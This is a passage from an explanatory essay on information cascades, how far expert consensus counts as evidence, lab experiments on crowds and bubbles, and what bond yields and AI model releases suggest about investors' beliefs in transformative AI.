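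In this model, even an unlimited crowd is right only 63% of the time. One investor who ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time, and 101 investors who voted without seeing each other's choices would be right 98% of the time. The thousandth investor in a cascade may have excellent private information, but nobody can learn it from their investment.

Prestige makes this worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the theory, describes a *fashion leader*, a person whom others regard as better informed. If the leader chooses first and is even slightly better informed, everyone follows at once, and the crowd's choice reflects only the leader's information. The survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the influence of senior judges.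 Start-ups raising money usually seek a famous investor first, because that makes it easier to attract others.

A cascade is easy to break, however, because so little information supports it. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a crowd reaches the correct answer when each person's private information is right 75% of the time. Without public information, the crowd is correct 81% of the time. If public information no better than one person's private information arrives ten times per thousand people on average, the figure rises to 98%. A few published tests of an AI system can therefore improve the crowd's judgement more than hundreds of additional investors would.

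The model may exaggerate how much information investors hide, because it gives them only two options. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that cascades usually don't arise when people can adjust their choices finely enough to reveal what they know. An investor who privately doubts a company might put in $20 million instead of $50 million. Anyone who saw the amount would learn something about that doubt, but someone reading a news report that only lists the investors would not.

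People also copy others for reasons other than to learn from them. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that a manager may imitate other managers to protect a reputation for ability. For example, a fund manager may keep the job after losing money on AI along with everyone else, but lose it after being the only one to miss a boom. Managers can keep copying for this reason even when they know that their private information supports a different decision.

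### Why prices can do better than headcounts

The investors in the cascade all pay the same amount, no matter how many people invested before them. In a stock market, the price rises as people buy, which gives doubters a reason to sell.

Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) how prices can spread knowledge that no single person has. In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. Tin users don't need to know which, because the higher price makes them use less. The knowledge of a few people therefore affects the decisions of thousands.

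In 1998, Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky used a similar idea to show how a moving price can prevent a cascade. Suppose a share will pay $1 if a technology works and nothing if it fails. If the public puts the probability of success at 63%, as in the cascade above, the share costs about 63 cents. An investor with bad private news values it at 53 cents and sells, while one with good news values it at 72 cents and buys. Because their trades reveal what they know, the price keeps moving towards the share's true value.

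This result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as trading without costs. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe work by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, who fitted a related model to data from the New York Stock Exchange. They found evidence that traders herded and that prices failed to reflect traders' private information.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, 1980) gives a more basic reason why prices can't be fully informative. Finding out whether a technology works costs money. If the price already reflected everything that research could discover, investors could save that money and just look at the price. But then nobody would do the research, and the price would reflect none of what it could discover. The market therefore settles where prices are wrong by just enough to make the research worth paying for.

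Grossman and Stiglitz also found that random trading doesn't necessarily make prices less informative. It hides what informed traders know, but it also gives them more to gain, so more people pay to become informed. In their model, these two effects exactly cancel. This is a decent reply to anyone who dismisses the share prices of AI companies because many of the buyers are excitable amateurs. But the reply holds only if informed people trade on what they think a company is worth, and can afford to wait until the price reaches that value.

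John Maynard Keynes doubted that professional investors act on their own judgements of what a company is worth. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor picks the faces they expect others to pick, rather than the ones they find prettiest, knowing that the others are guessing too. Similarly, an investor who plans to sell in three months may buy shares in an AI company even if they think the shares are overpriced. The purchase is then evidence of what the investor expects other people to believe.

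Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) why informed traders may also be unable to correct a price. The usual way to bet against a company is to *sell short*, which means borrowing its shares, selling them and buying them back later, hopefully for less. Suppose a fund sells short at $100 a share because it has correctly worked out that the shares are worth $60. If the price first rises to $150, the fund has lost $50 a share on paper, even though the bet is now better than before.

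The fund is probably managing other people's money, and its clients can't easily tell a good bet that needs time from a bad one. If they withdraw their money, the fund has to buy the shares back at $150, which pushes the price up further. Managers know this, so they may make only small bets, even against prices they are sure are wrong. Fergusq was therefore right that betting against an overvalued company is dangerous, even for someone who knows its true value. A high price that lasts for months may mean that informed traders agree with it, or only that they can't afford to bet against it.

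### Private funding rounds

Sceptics have even less influence on the valuation of a private company. Nobody can borrow its shares and sell them, so an investor who thinks the company is worthless can only decline to invest. News reports usually name the investors who joined a funding round but rarely those who declined.

More judges can make a valuation less accurate when the most optimistic one sets it. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and investors' estimates are correct on average, with independent errors and a standard deviation of $3 billion. The average of many estimates would be close to $10 billion. But if investors bid what they think the company is worth and it sells to the highest bidder, the expected price is about $14.6 billion with ten investors and about $17.5 billion with a hundred.

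Experienced investors know about this problem and bid less than their own estimates. A company may also accept a lower price from an investor who brings useful contacts. So the real error is probably smaller than in the example, but the sceptics' estimates still have little effect on the price.

Private rounds also lack the moving price that prevents cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a 1992 model by Ivo Welch in which a company sells shares at one fixed price to investors who decide in turn. If the investors' private information is poor, the company does best to set a price so low that even those with bad news buy. Everyone then buys, so the sale gives no evidence of what any of them knew. Welch was describing initial public offerings, but a private round at an agreed price is similar in this respect. A company that attracts more money than it asked for may have done so because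 it set a low price.

The survey also describes a model in which cascades can occur even though prices move, because the same asset, such as shares in a privately held company, is worth more to some buyers than to others. Buyers with a strong enough reason of their own to want the shares will buy them regardless of what their private information suggests. A chip manufacturer that expects orders from an AI laboratory may be such a buyer.

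Private investors do have inside information. By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, they also have more reason to do their own research, since they have no public price to rely on. One careful private investor may therefore know more than thousands of people who trade public shares, but a private valuation is still not the opinion of the market.

### When agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge

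Experts' opinions don't usually come with a market price, so an outsider who wants to count them needs another way to find out whether the experts are copying one another. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are.

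Goldman's reason is again a likelihood ratio. Suppose that expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees. The ratio for the two beliefs together is X's own ratio multiplied by

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

A slavish follower agrees with probability 1 in either case, so this factor is 1 and X's ratio stays the same. The third investor in the cascade is in this position after two investments. Goldman called such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

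Experts' agreement can be useful evidence even if their judgements aren't completely independent. If Y would accept 90% of X's true claims but only 60% of X's false ones, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim of X's is true by 1.5. A researcher who just repeats a famous colleague's forecast adds no evidence, but one who checked the calculation and would have complained about a mistake does, even if the idea came entirely from the colleague. Someone counting experts should therefore ask what each of them would have said if the claim had been false.

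Boaz Miller, another philosopher, asked what explains a consensus as a whole. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), he argued that a consensus deserves trust when the best explanation for it is that the experts know the answer. They might instead agree because they share an interest or a prejudice. Miller gave three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation:

1. The experts mean the same thing by the claim and apply the same standards of evidence.
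2. Their agreement appears to rest on several different kinds of evidence.
3. They come from different backgrounds and have different interests.

A consensus that AI models can write useful software could meet these conditions fairly easily. People broadly agree on what it means for a program to work, and the evidence includes test results and programmers' experience. Many of them would gain nothing by exaggerating what the models can do, and some have reason to hope the models fail.

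A consensus that AGI is near would be weaker evidence, because the experts may define AGI differently and much of their evidence may come from extending the same trends. If most of them worked for AI companies or owned shares in them, a shared interest would explain their agreement about as well as knowledge would. An outsider could test this by asking experts who have no stake in AI, or who would lose money if AGI came soon.

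## Laboratory experiments on crowds and markets

Condorcet's theorem and the cascade model describe how idealised judges behave. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people behave the same way, because experimenters control what each person sees and can compare each answer with the truth.

### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, each in a separate cubicle. They answered every question five times and earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question.

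Lorenz and colleagues asked students how many murders had been registered in Switzerland. The correct answer was 198. The median first answer was fairly close, at 170, but a few wild guesses pulled the ordinary average up to 838. When students could see each other's answers, the answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's estimate became hardly any more accurate, as measured by the geometric mean, which very high guesses affect less. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so anyone consulting the group would have got less reliable guidance despite the greater agreement.

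The students may still have learned from each other. When errors are squared, the error of a group's average equals the average error of its members minus the variance of their answers. So if the answers move closer together and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average.

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 110. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 90 and 100. Their average is still 95, though each guess is now 10 closer to the truth. But the range an outsider hears has narrowed to 90 to 100, which puts the truth at its edge.

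Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, obtained a more encouraging result. They recruited 1,360 people online and paid them for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some participants joined networks of 40, which were either decentralised, where everyone had the same number of connections, or centralised, where one person had far more than anyone else. They answered once alone, then twice more after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. A control group answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

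In his doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) reports that in the decentralised networks the spread of answers fell by 43%, the average error of individuals by 23%, and the error of the group's median by 12%. In the centralised networks, groups were as likely to become less accurate as more accurate, because the result depended on what the central person believed.

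Becker gives two reasons why the decentralised groups improved. First, when people estimate a large number, most guess too low and a few guess far too high, so the average is above the median. As people move towards the average, the median rises towards the truth. Second, people with more accurate first answers tended to change them less, which gave them more influence on the group.

Lorenz and colleagues found no such improvement, and Becker's explanation is that their experiment was too small to detect a modest gain. It had only 24 group results for each condition, and the groups' errors did fall slightly. The shape of the network doesn't explain the result, since all the students had equal access to each other's answers. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, and both found that the answers converged much more than the group's accuracy improved.

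Equal influence isn't always best, however. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with equal influence when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their average, but better with unequal influence when a few estimates were extremely high, because an equal average gives those estimates full weight. This analysis assumes that any exchange of opinions makes influence less equal, which is plausible but hard to check.

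Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can be extreme too, since a date can be centuries away but can't be in the past. AI researchers who read each other's forecasts may well improve their own. But an outsider's confidence in the forecasts shouldn't rise as much as the forecasts converge. One of Becker's two reasons why forecasts improve may also fail here, because the people who refuse to change their forecasts may be defending a reputation or a company rather than a better estimate.

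### Copying earlier choices

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used two urns to produce cascades among 72 undergraduates. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". The experimenter secretly chose an urn by rolling a die. Six students then took turns looking privately at one ball from that urn and announcing which urn they thought had been chosen. Each ball was put back before the next student's turn. Students earned $2 for a correct answer.

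A student who sees a single ball can guess the urn correctly two-thirds of the time. Once the first two students have announced the same urn, a third should copy them even after seeing a ball that points to the other urn, like the third investor in the cascade model. The order of the balls made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn. If everyone reasoned perfectly and trusted their own ball whenever the evidence was balanced, one cascade in five would do so.

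People copy others less readily than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own information, they earned only 53% of what they could have, barely better than choosing at random. Their reluctance to follow cost them money but helped observers, because their choices continued to reveal what they knew. The choices of a long line of investors may therefore reveal more information than the cascade model predicts.

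How much people copy others also depends on what they are paid for. Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the urn experiment with different rewards. Participants copied more when they earned money for agreeing with the majority, and relied more on their own information when everyone earned money if the majority was right. Fund managers who imitate each other to protect their reputations are closer to the participants who were paid for agreeing.

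### Markets that pool information and markets that don't

In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988), Plott and Sunder tested whether trading can combine what different people know. They drew one of three states, X, Y or Z, and ran markets in securities whose payment depended on the draw. If the state was X, half the traders learned that it wasn't Y, and the other half learned that it wasn't Z. No trader knew the state, but together they had enough information to work it out.

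In a hypothetical example, a security pays $6 in state X, $2 in state Y and $1 in state Z, and the states are equally likely. If the true state is X, traders who have ruled out Y value the security at $3.50, and those who have ruled out Z value it at $4. Nobody has a reason to pay more than $4 on private information alone. The price can reach $6 only if traders learn from each other's bids.

Prices did come close to the correct value when there was one security that paid every trader the same amount. They also did so when the experimenters replaced it with three securities, each paying in only one state. When the state was X, traders who knew it wasn't Y could sell the Y security, those who knew it wasn't Z could sell the Z security, and only the X security kept its value.

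Trading failed to pool the traders' information when the only security paid different traders different amounts. A high bid could mean either that the bidder had good news or that the security was worth more to that bidder, so the other traders couldn't work out what the bidder knew.

Even the successful designs may not work reliably. Brice Corgnet and colleagues repeated them decades later and found much weaker evidence that the traders had pooled their information.

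Shares in an AI company resemble the design that failed, because some buyers, such as chip manufacturers, have their own reasons to want them. A contract that pays only if an AI system passes a named test by a certain date would be closer to the three separate securities, because its price concerns one question.

### Prices above a value that everyone could calculate

In Plott and Sunder's markets, traders had to discover what a security was worth. Smith, Suchanek and Williams told their traders everything they needed to calculate it (*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, 1988). In one common version, a share paid a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, each equally likely, after each of 15 trading periods, and was worthless afterwards. The average dividend was 24 cents, so the share was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each period.

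In 14 of the 22 experiments, prices rose well above this value and then crashed. The high prices couldn't have reflected private information about the dividends, because nobody had any. Smith and colleagues thought traders were uncertain how others would behave, so even someone who knew the share's value might pay more in the hope of reselling it.

Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001) ran markets in which buyers couldn't resell, and prices still rose too high. The hope of reselling at a profit therefore can't be the whole explanation, and some buyers must have misunderstood what they were buying. Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl (2012) found that prices stayed much closer to the correct value when they described the shares as stock in a gold mine that was running out. Many participants in the earlier experiments had apparently not understood that the shares would lose value.

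AI shares don't lose value on a fixed schedule, so the figure of 14 in 22 is not evidence of how often AI investors overpay. But the experiments show that a price can rise for a long time without anyone having learned good news. An analyst who infers technical progress from a rising share price needs a reason to rule this out.

Experience made bubbles less likely in the 1988 experiments, but it doesn't always prevent them when market conditions change. Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) trained traders until their prices were accurate, then gave them more cash and made the dividends less certain, and bubbles returned. Professional investors who learned caution from the dot-com crash may likewise have learned it for conditions that no longer hold.

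### How people read a consensus

People who learn about AI from the news rarely see the original evidence, but they see many reports that agree. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether readers notice where such agreement comes from. In four experiments, people read articles that supported the same conclusion and drew either on several independent primary sources or on a single shared one. Readers were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even when they had just said that a consensus among independent sources was more believable.

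*Navigating Health Claims on Social Media* (Simmonds, Ransom and Stephens, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, in which one expert organisation cited repeatedly was as persuasive as four organisations cited once each. The four were more persuasive only when the researchers made it clear that they were independent.

Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, varied the number of messages separately from the number of people sending them. The 344 participants read made-up social media posts about 20 topics. In a model fitted to the results, the number of posts on each side moved beliefs nearly twice as much as the number of different people posting. Whether the posts gave new arguments or repeated the same one made very little difference.

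People do better when someone tells them how reliable each source is. In *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017) asked 146 Dutch people how many laypeople it would take to outweigh one expert. In one scenario, a marketing professor who is right 80% of the time says a car-free street will bring more customers to its shops. Road workers, who are right 52.5% of the time, say it won't.

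The professor's opinion multiplies the odds that the plan will work by 4, and each road worker's opinion divides them by about 1.1, so it takes 14 road workers to outweigh the professor. Outweighing an expert who is right 95% of the time would take 74 laypeople who are right 51% of the time.

Participants' average answers followed such calculations fairly well. The calculations explained 54% of the variation in those answers, or 91% without the scenarios in which the expert was right 99.99% of the time. In those scenarios the correct number could exceed 200, but participants rarely answered above 50.

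The calculation assumes that the road workers judge independently. The participants also knew how often each source was right, and nobody has a comparable figure for people who forecast AGI.

Simmonds and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 99 people rated 12 health claims before and after reading replies from other users. On a 100-point scale, one reply that took a clear side moved beliefs by about 9 points, two by 15 and three by 20. Four replies moved them by only 20 points, and five by only 22.

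We would expect this if people assume that later sources have mostly seen the same evidence as earlier ones. But the replies on each claim all reworded a single argument, so readers may just have stopped learning anything new. Health organisations were only slightly more persuasive than ordinary users, although each represents many experts.

These experiments suggest that people somewhat discount a long list of supporters but seldom check where the supporters got their information. Ten articles that quote one bank's forecast of AI profits could therefore persuade readers about as much as ten separate forecasts.

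### Why forecasts of AGI are harder than laboratory tasks

Lorenz and Becker could measure accuracy because they knew the number of murders or sweets, and Anderson and Holt could because they knew which urn they had chosen. Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2040, and even in 2040 people may still disagree about whether a system counts as AGI. Until such forecasts can be scored, nobody can tell whether a group of forecasters is becoming more accurate as its members converge.

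Feedback is also much quicker in the laboratory. Traders in the bubble experiments received a dividend after every period and could return for another session after seeing prices crash. A forecaster of AGI may wait decades for a single result. An investor may sell at a large profit long before anyone knows whether the forecast behind the price was right, and that profit is then a reward for something other than accuracy about AGI.

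Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. The students' guesses had no effect on the number of murders in Switzerland, but a widely believed forecast that AGI is near can attract money that speeds up research, or regulation that slows it down. Lorenz and colleagues noted the same problem with predictions about elections and climate change.

Claims about what AI systems can do now, or will be able to do in a few months, resemble the laboratory tasks more closely. Someone who predicts that a model will pass a particular test by next spring will soon find out whether they were right, and so will everyone who copied the prediction.

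## What bond and share prices say about AI

It may take decades to find out whether a forecast of AGI was right, but investors trade 30-year government bonds every day, at prices that depend on what they expect to happen over those 30 years. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that bond prices show whether investors expect transformative AI. They concluded that investors thought it unlikely within the next 30 years.

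### Why both fast growth and extinction should raise interest rates

The *real interest rate* is the interest rate minus expected inflation. It is the reward for spending later instead of now, so it has to be higher when people have less reason to save. Transformative AI could weaken that reason whether people expect it to go well or badly. If they expect it to make them much richer, they will want to spend some of that wealth early, and if they expect it to kill everyone, they will see no use in saving.

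Suppose someone spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $110,000 next year. An extra dollar is worth less to people who have more. If we assume for simplicity that its value is inversely proportional to spending, an extra dollar next year is worth 100/110, or about 91%, of a dollar now, so this person will lend only if the interest rate is at least 10%. If they instead expect their spending to stay the same but see a 10% chance that everyone will be dead next year, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, and they need an interest rate of about 11%.

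A standard formula combines these reasons:

r ≈ δ + m + γg − ½γ²σ²

- r is the yearly real interest rate.
- δ is impatience, the extent to which people prefer spending now just because it is sooner.
- m is the yearly risk of extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, which is what people spend on goods and services.
- γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the example above it is 1.
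- σ is the standard deviation of growth, a measure of how uncertain growth is. The last term is negative because people who fear a bad year save more as a precaution.

If δ is 1%, γ is 1 and the other terms are zero, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper in which the three economists developed the argument, considers growth of 30% a year. That would raise the rate to 31%, whereas real rates in the paper's historical data never went above 5%. The result depends heavily on γ, for which economists usually choose a value between 0.5 and 5. Over that range, raising growth from 2% to 10% adds between 4 and 40 percentage points to the interest rate.

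But investors are never certain about the future, and a small probability of transformative AI hardly affects the rate. The table gives the yearly real rate on a 30-year bond for different probabilities that growth jumps from 2% to 10% a year after 20 years, with δ at 1% and γ at 1. The last column gives the rate if growth stays at 2% but humanity may die out before the bond pays.

| Probability | Growth jumps to 10% after 20 years | Extinction within 30 years |
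|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 1% | 3.02% | 3.03% |
| 10% | 3.19% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 4.07% | 5.31% |

Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI likely, but they don't show whether investors put its probability at 1% or nearly zero. This is because a 1% chance of a jump in growth would raise rates by just 0.03 points, even if the jump came after only five years. Chappell asked readers to grant a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and the bond market provides almost no evidence against that.

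### Long timelines or a mistaken market

In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, and at the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues suggested that, with rates this low, either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they are badly underestimating how soon it will come. If investors are wrong, anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that the mistake would be worth at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone.

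Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. With the example's values of δ and γ, that rate would imply expected growth of 1.75% a year, which is ordinary. Halperin thought the rise since the pandemic was probably due to central banks' efforts to reduce inflation, and that companies borrowing to build data centres were probably pushing rates up too. That borrowing raises rates whether or not the data centres produce fast growth.

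The most common objection, mentioned above, is that investors who expect to be dead or extremely rich soon have little reason to bet on transformative AI. They can spend more now, but a small number of people can't spend enough to change an economy's interest rate. However, a bet on rising rates pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, possibly years before the technology arrives, so the objection is strongest if most investors will remain unconvinced until just before then. The bet is also risky for the reason Shleifer and Vishny gave, since a trader who is right may run out of money before other investors agree.

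People do seem to plan less for a future they may not see, which weakens another objection, that people may not save less when they expect to die. The available evidence concerns individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The effect of expected extinction could be larger, because someone who expects only their own death can still save for their children.

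The prospect of growth may have less effect on saving than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker's objection that growth also brings better and entirely new goods. People who expect AI to develop a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life may want to save for it, because no amount of money can buy it today. Growth might also leave saving unchanged if people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, and everyone gets richer together. Chow and colleagues accept that growth would not raise rates in these cases, but note that the risk of extinction still would.

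Greater uncertainty can make the rate fall even when expected growth rises. If δ is 1%, γ is 2 and growth is certain to be 2%, the formula gives a rate of 5%. If expected growth doubles to 4% but its standard deviation rises to 20%, the rate falls to 1 + 8 − 8 = 1%. This is an extreme example, because it implies about a one in six chance that consumption falls by around 15% or more in a year. But someone who thinks AI could either enrich or impoverish them may well want to save more.

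Chow and colleagues also checked whether higher growth goes with higher rates in historical data. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their return is already a real rate. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is weaker than it seems because many of the periods overlap and the four economies often grow at the same time. Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds the relationship in a comparison across countries. They add that earlier researchers who used short-term rates or other measures of inflation found a weak or negative relationship. These economies have never grown at 10% a year for decades, let alone 30%, so predictions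 about interest rates at such speeds rest on theory.

### Bond yields around the release of new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi wanted to know whether investors change their minds when they get news about AI. They measured how bond *yields* changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and keeps it until it pays out, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

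Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a fall of that size raises the price by about 2%. The decline began roughly 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because people outside the companies had already tried some of the models.

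Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to see whether chance could explain the result. In one, they drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and checked how often yields moved as much around those dates. In the other, they kept the real release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had nothing to do with yields and the test's other assumptions held.

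Andrews and Farboodi corrected their results for the number of bonds they tested. Using the 15 trading days before and after each release, they found p-values of 0.039 for the random dates and 0.080 for the shifted data. With 30 days on either side, the p-values were 0.132 and 0.150. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so only the 15-day result for the random dates is significant.

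The 30 releases also provide less information than 30 separate events would. Thirty windows of 31 trading days total 930 days, but the period had only about 800, so bond traders were often reacting to several releases at once. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the effects, but it assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects can be added together.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how predictions changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast when the first general AI system will appear. The reliability of Metaculus is a separate question. The median prediction moved closer to the present around the time of 17 releases, which they call "faster", and further away around the time of 13, which they call "slower".

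Yields fell mainly around the "faster" releases. The corrected p-values for these releases were 0.007 and 0.030 with the 15-day window, and 0.040 and 0.120 with the 30-day window. None of the results for the "slower" releases was significant.

A significant result for one group and not for the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when they are this small. A better test is whether yields fell more around releases that shortened the forecasts more. Yields did follow this pattern with the 15-day window (corrected p = 0.003), but the relationship was not significant with the 30-day window (p = 0.441).

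One release date, 14 March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse could itself have moved bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi found that leaving out any single date changed little. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates made the result for "faster" releases statistically insignificant, although yields still fell.

### Why falling yields are a puzzle

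If investors reason as Chow and colleagues suggest, yields should rise when a release brings transformative AI closer. When yields fall instead, the simplest interpretation is that the news disappointed investors. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question with "No" when it introduced an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Halperin also thought the result would suggest "the market on average has been disappointed".

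This interpretation doesn't fit the split between releases very well, because yields fell most when forecasters thought AI was progressing faster than expected. It also implies a fall in expected growth that is hard to believe. In a simple model with γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases in three years, this adds up to 1.47 points, so investors who had expected growth of 2% would now expect about 0.5%.

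Alternatively, each release might have lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 percentage points. The total drop would be 2.93 percentage points, so investors would have had to put the probability at 2.93% a year or more when ChatGPT came out. Real interest rates were then too low to make such a high estimate likely.

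Andrews and Farboodi had another reason to doubt that extreme outcomes explain everything. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. But around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, though the difference was only marginally significant.

Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because AI news seems to move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI. But they don't claim to know what investors expect from it. Several economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower yields.

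#### Safer government debt

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, starts from the fact that the US government has to pay its bondholders out of future taxes. If AI makes the economy grow faster, tax revenue will rise much more than spending. By the US Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, growth that is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Good news about AI would therefore make government debt safer, and investors would accept a lower yield on it.

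The three economists estimated that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, now about $32 trillion. The estimate already allows for the higher interest rates that growth would bring, which roughly halve the gain. KfW (2026), Germany's state development bank, also found in a simulation that growth from AI could make US debt more sustainable. Both the economists and KfW warn that Congress might spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, as it did with the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

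Andrews and Farboodi found little evidence for this explanation. If investors thought US debt was becoming safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but it hardly changed around most releases. The gap between corporate and government bond yields should also have widened, because corporate bonds would have looked riskier by comparison, but it did not widen around "faster" releases. Neither check is conclusive, since AI news can also change how risky the companies are.

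#### Gains that go to shareholders

Caleb Maresca argues that if AI makes shareholders rich but lowers wages, workers may expect to consume less in future even though the economy is growing. They will then save more, and if they hold most of the safe bonds, interest rates can fall. In the model summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the real rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

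This result depends on shareholders not borrowing heavily from workers to spend their expected gains early, because such borrowing would push rates back up. Shareholders might hold back because lenders limit their borrowing or because the gains are too uncertain. The economist Scott Sumner finds the assumptions about income in such models implausible. In their original post, Chow and colleagues made the related point that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy.

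Maresca's own work shows how much the assumptions matter. Blockworks, a financial newsletter, contrasts this model with an earlier one of his in which AI raised interest rates to as much as 16%. Maresca says the two papers cover the range of theoretical possibilities. That range is so wide that we can't infer what investors believe about AI from an interest rate alone.

#### More savings from the wealthy

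Ricardo Caballero's explanation also begins with rising wealth at the top, but it doesn't require workers to lose anything. Wealthy households save a larger fraction of their money. If AI makes their shares more valuable, they have more to save, and their demand for safe assets pushes down the yields on those assets. Low interest rates can then support high share prices and more investment in AI.

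If Caballero's explanation is right, share prices should rise when a model release pushes yields down. But Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, nor Nvidia's shares moved much around the releases. This counts against the explanation for these particular falls in yields. It is not decisive, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time and their owners' gains would not have appeared in the index.

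#### Models that anyone can download

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, questioned whether the releases in the original study were typical. Almost all of them were *closed* models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. He added *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 24 closed and 23 open. Long-term yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones, by about 0.1 points in each case. When he combined all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

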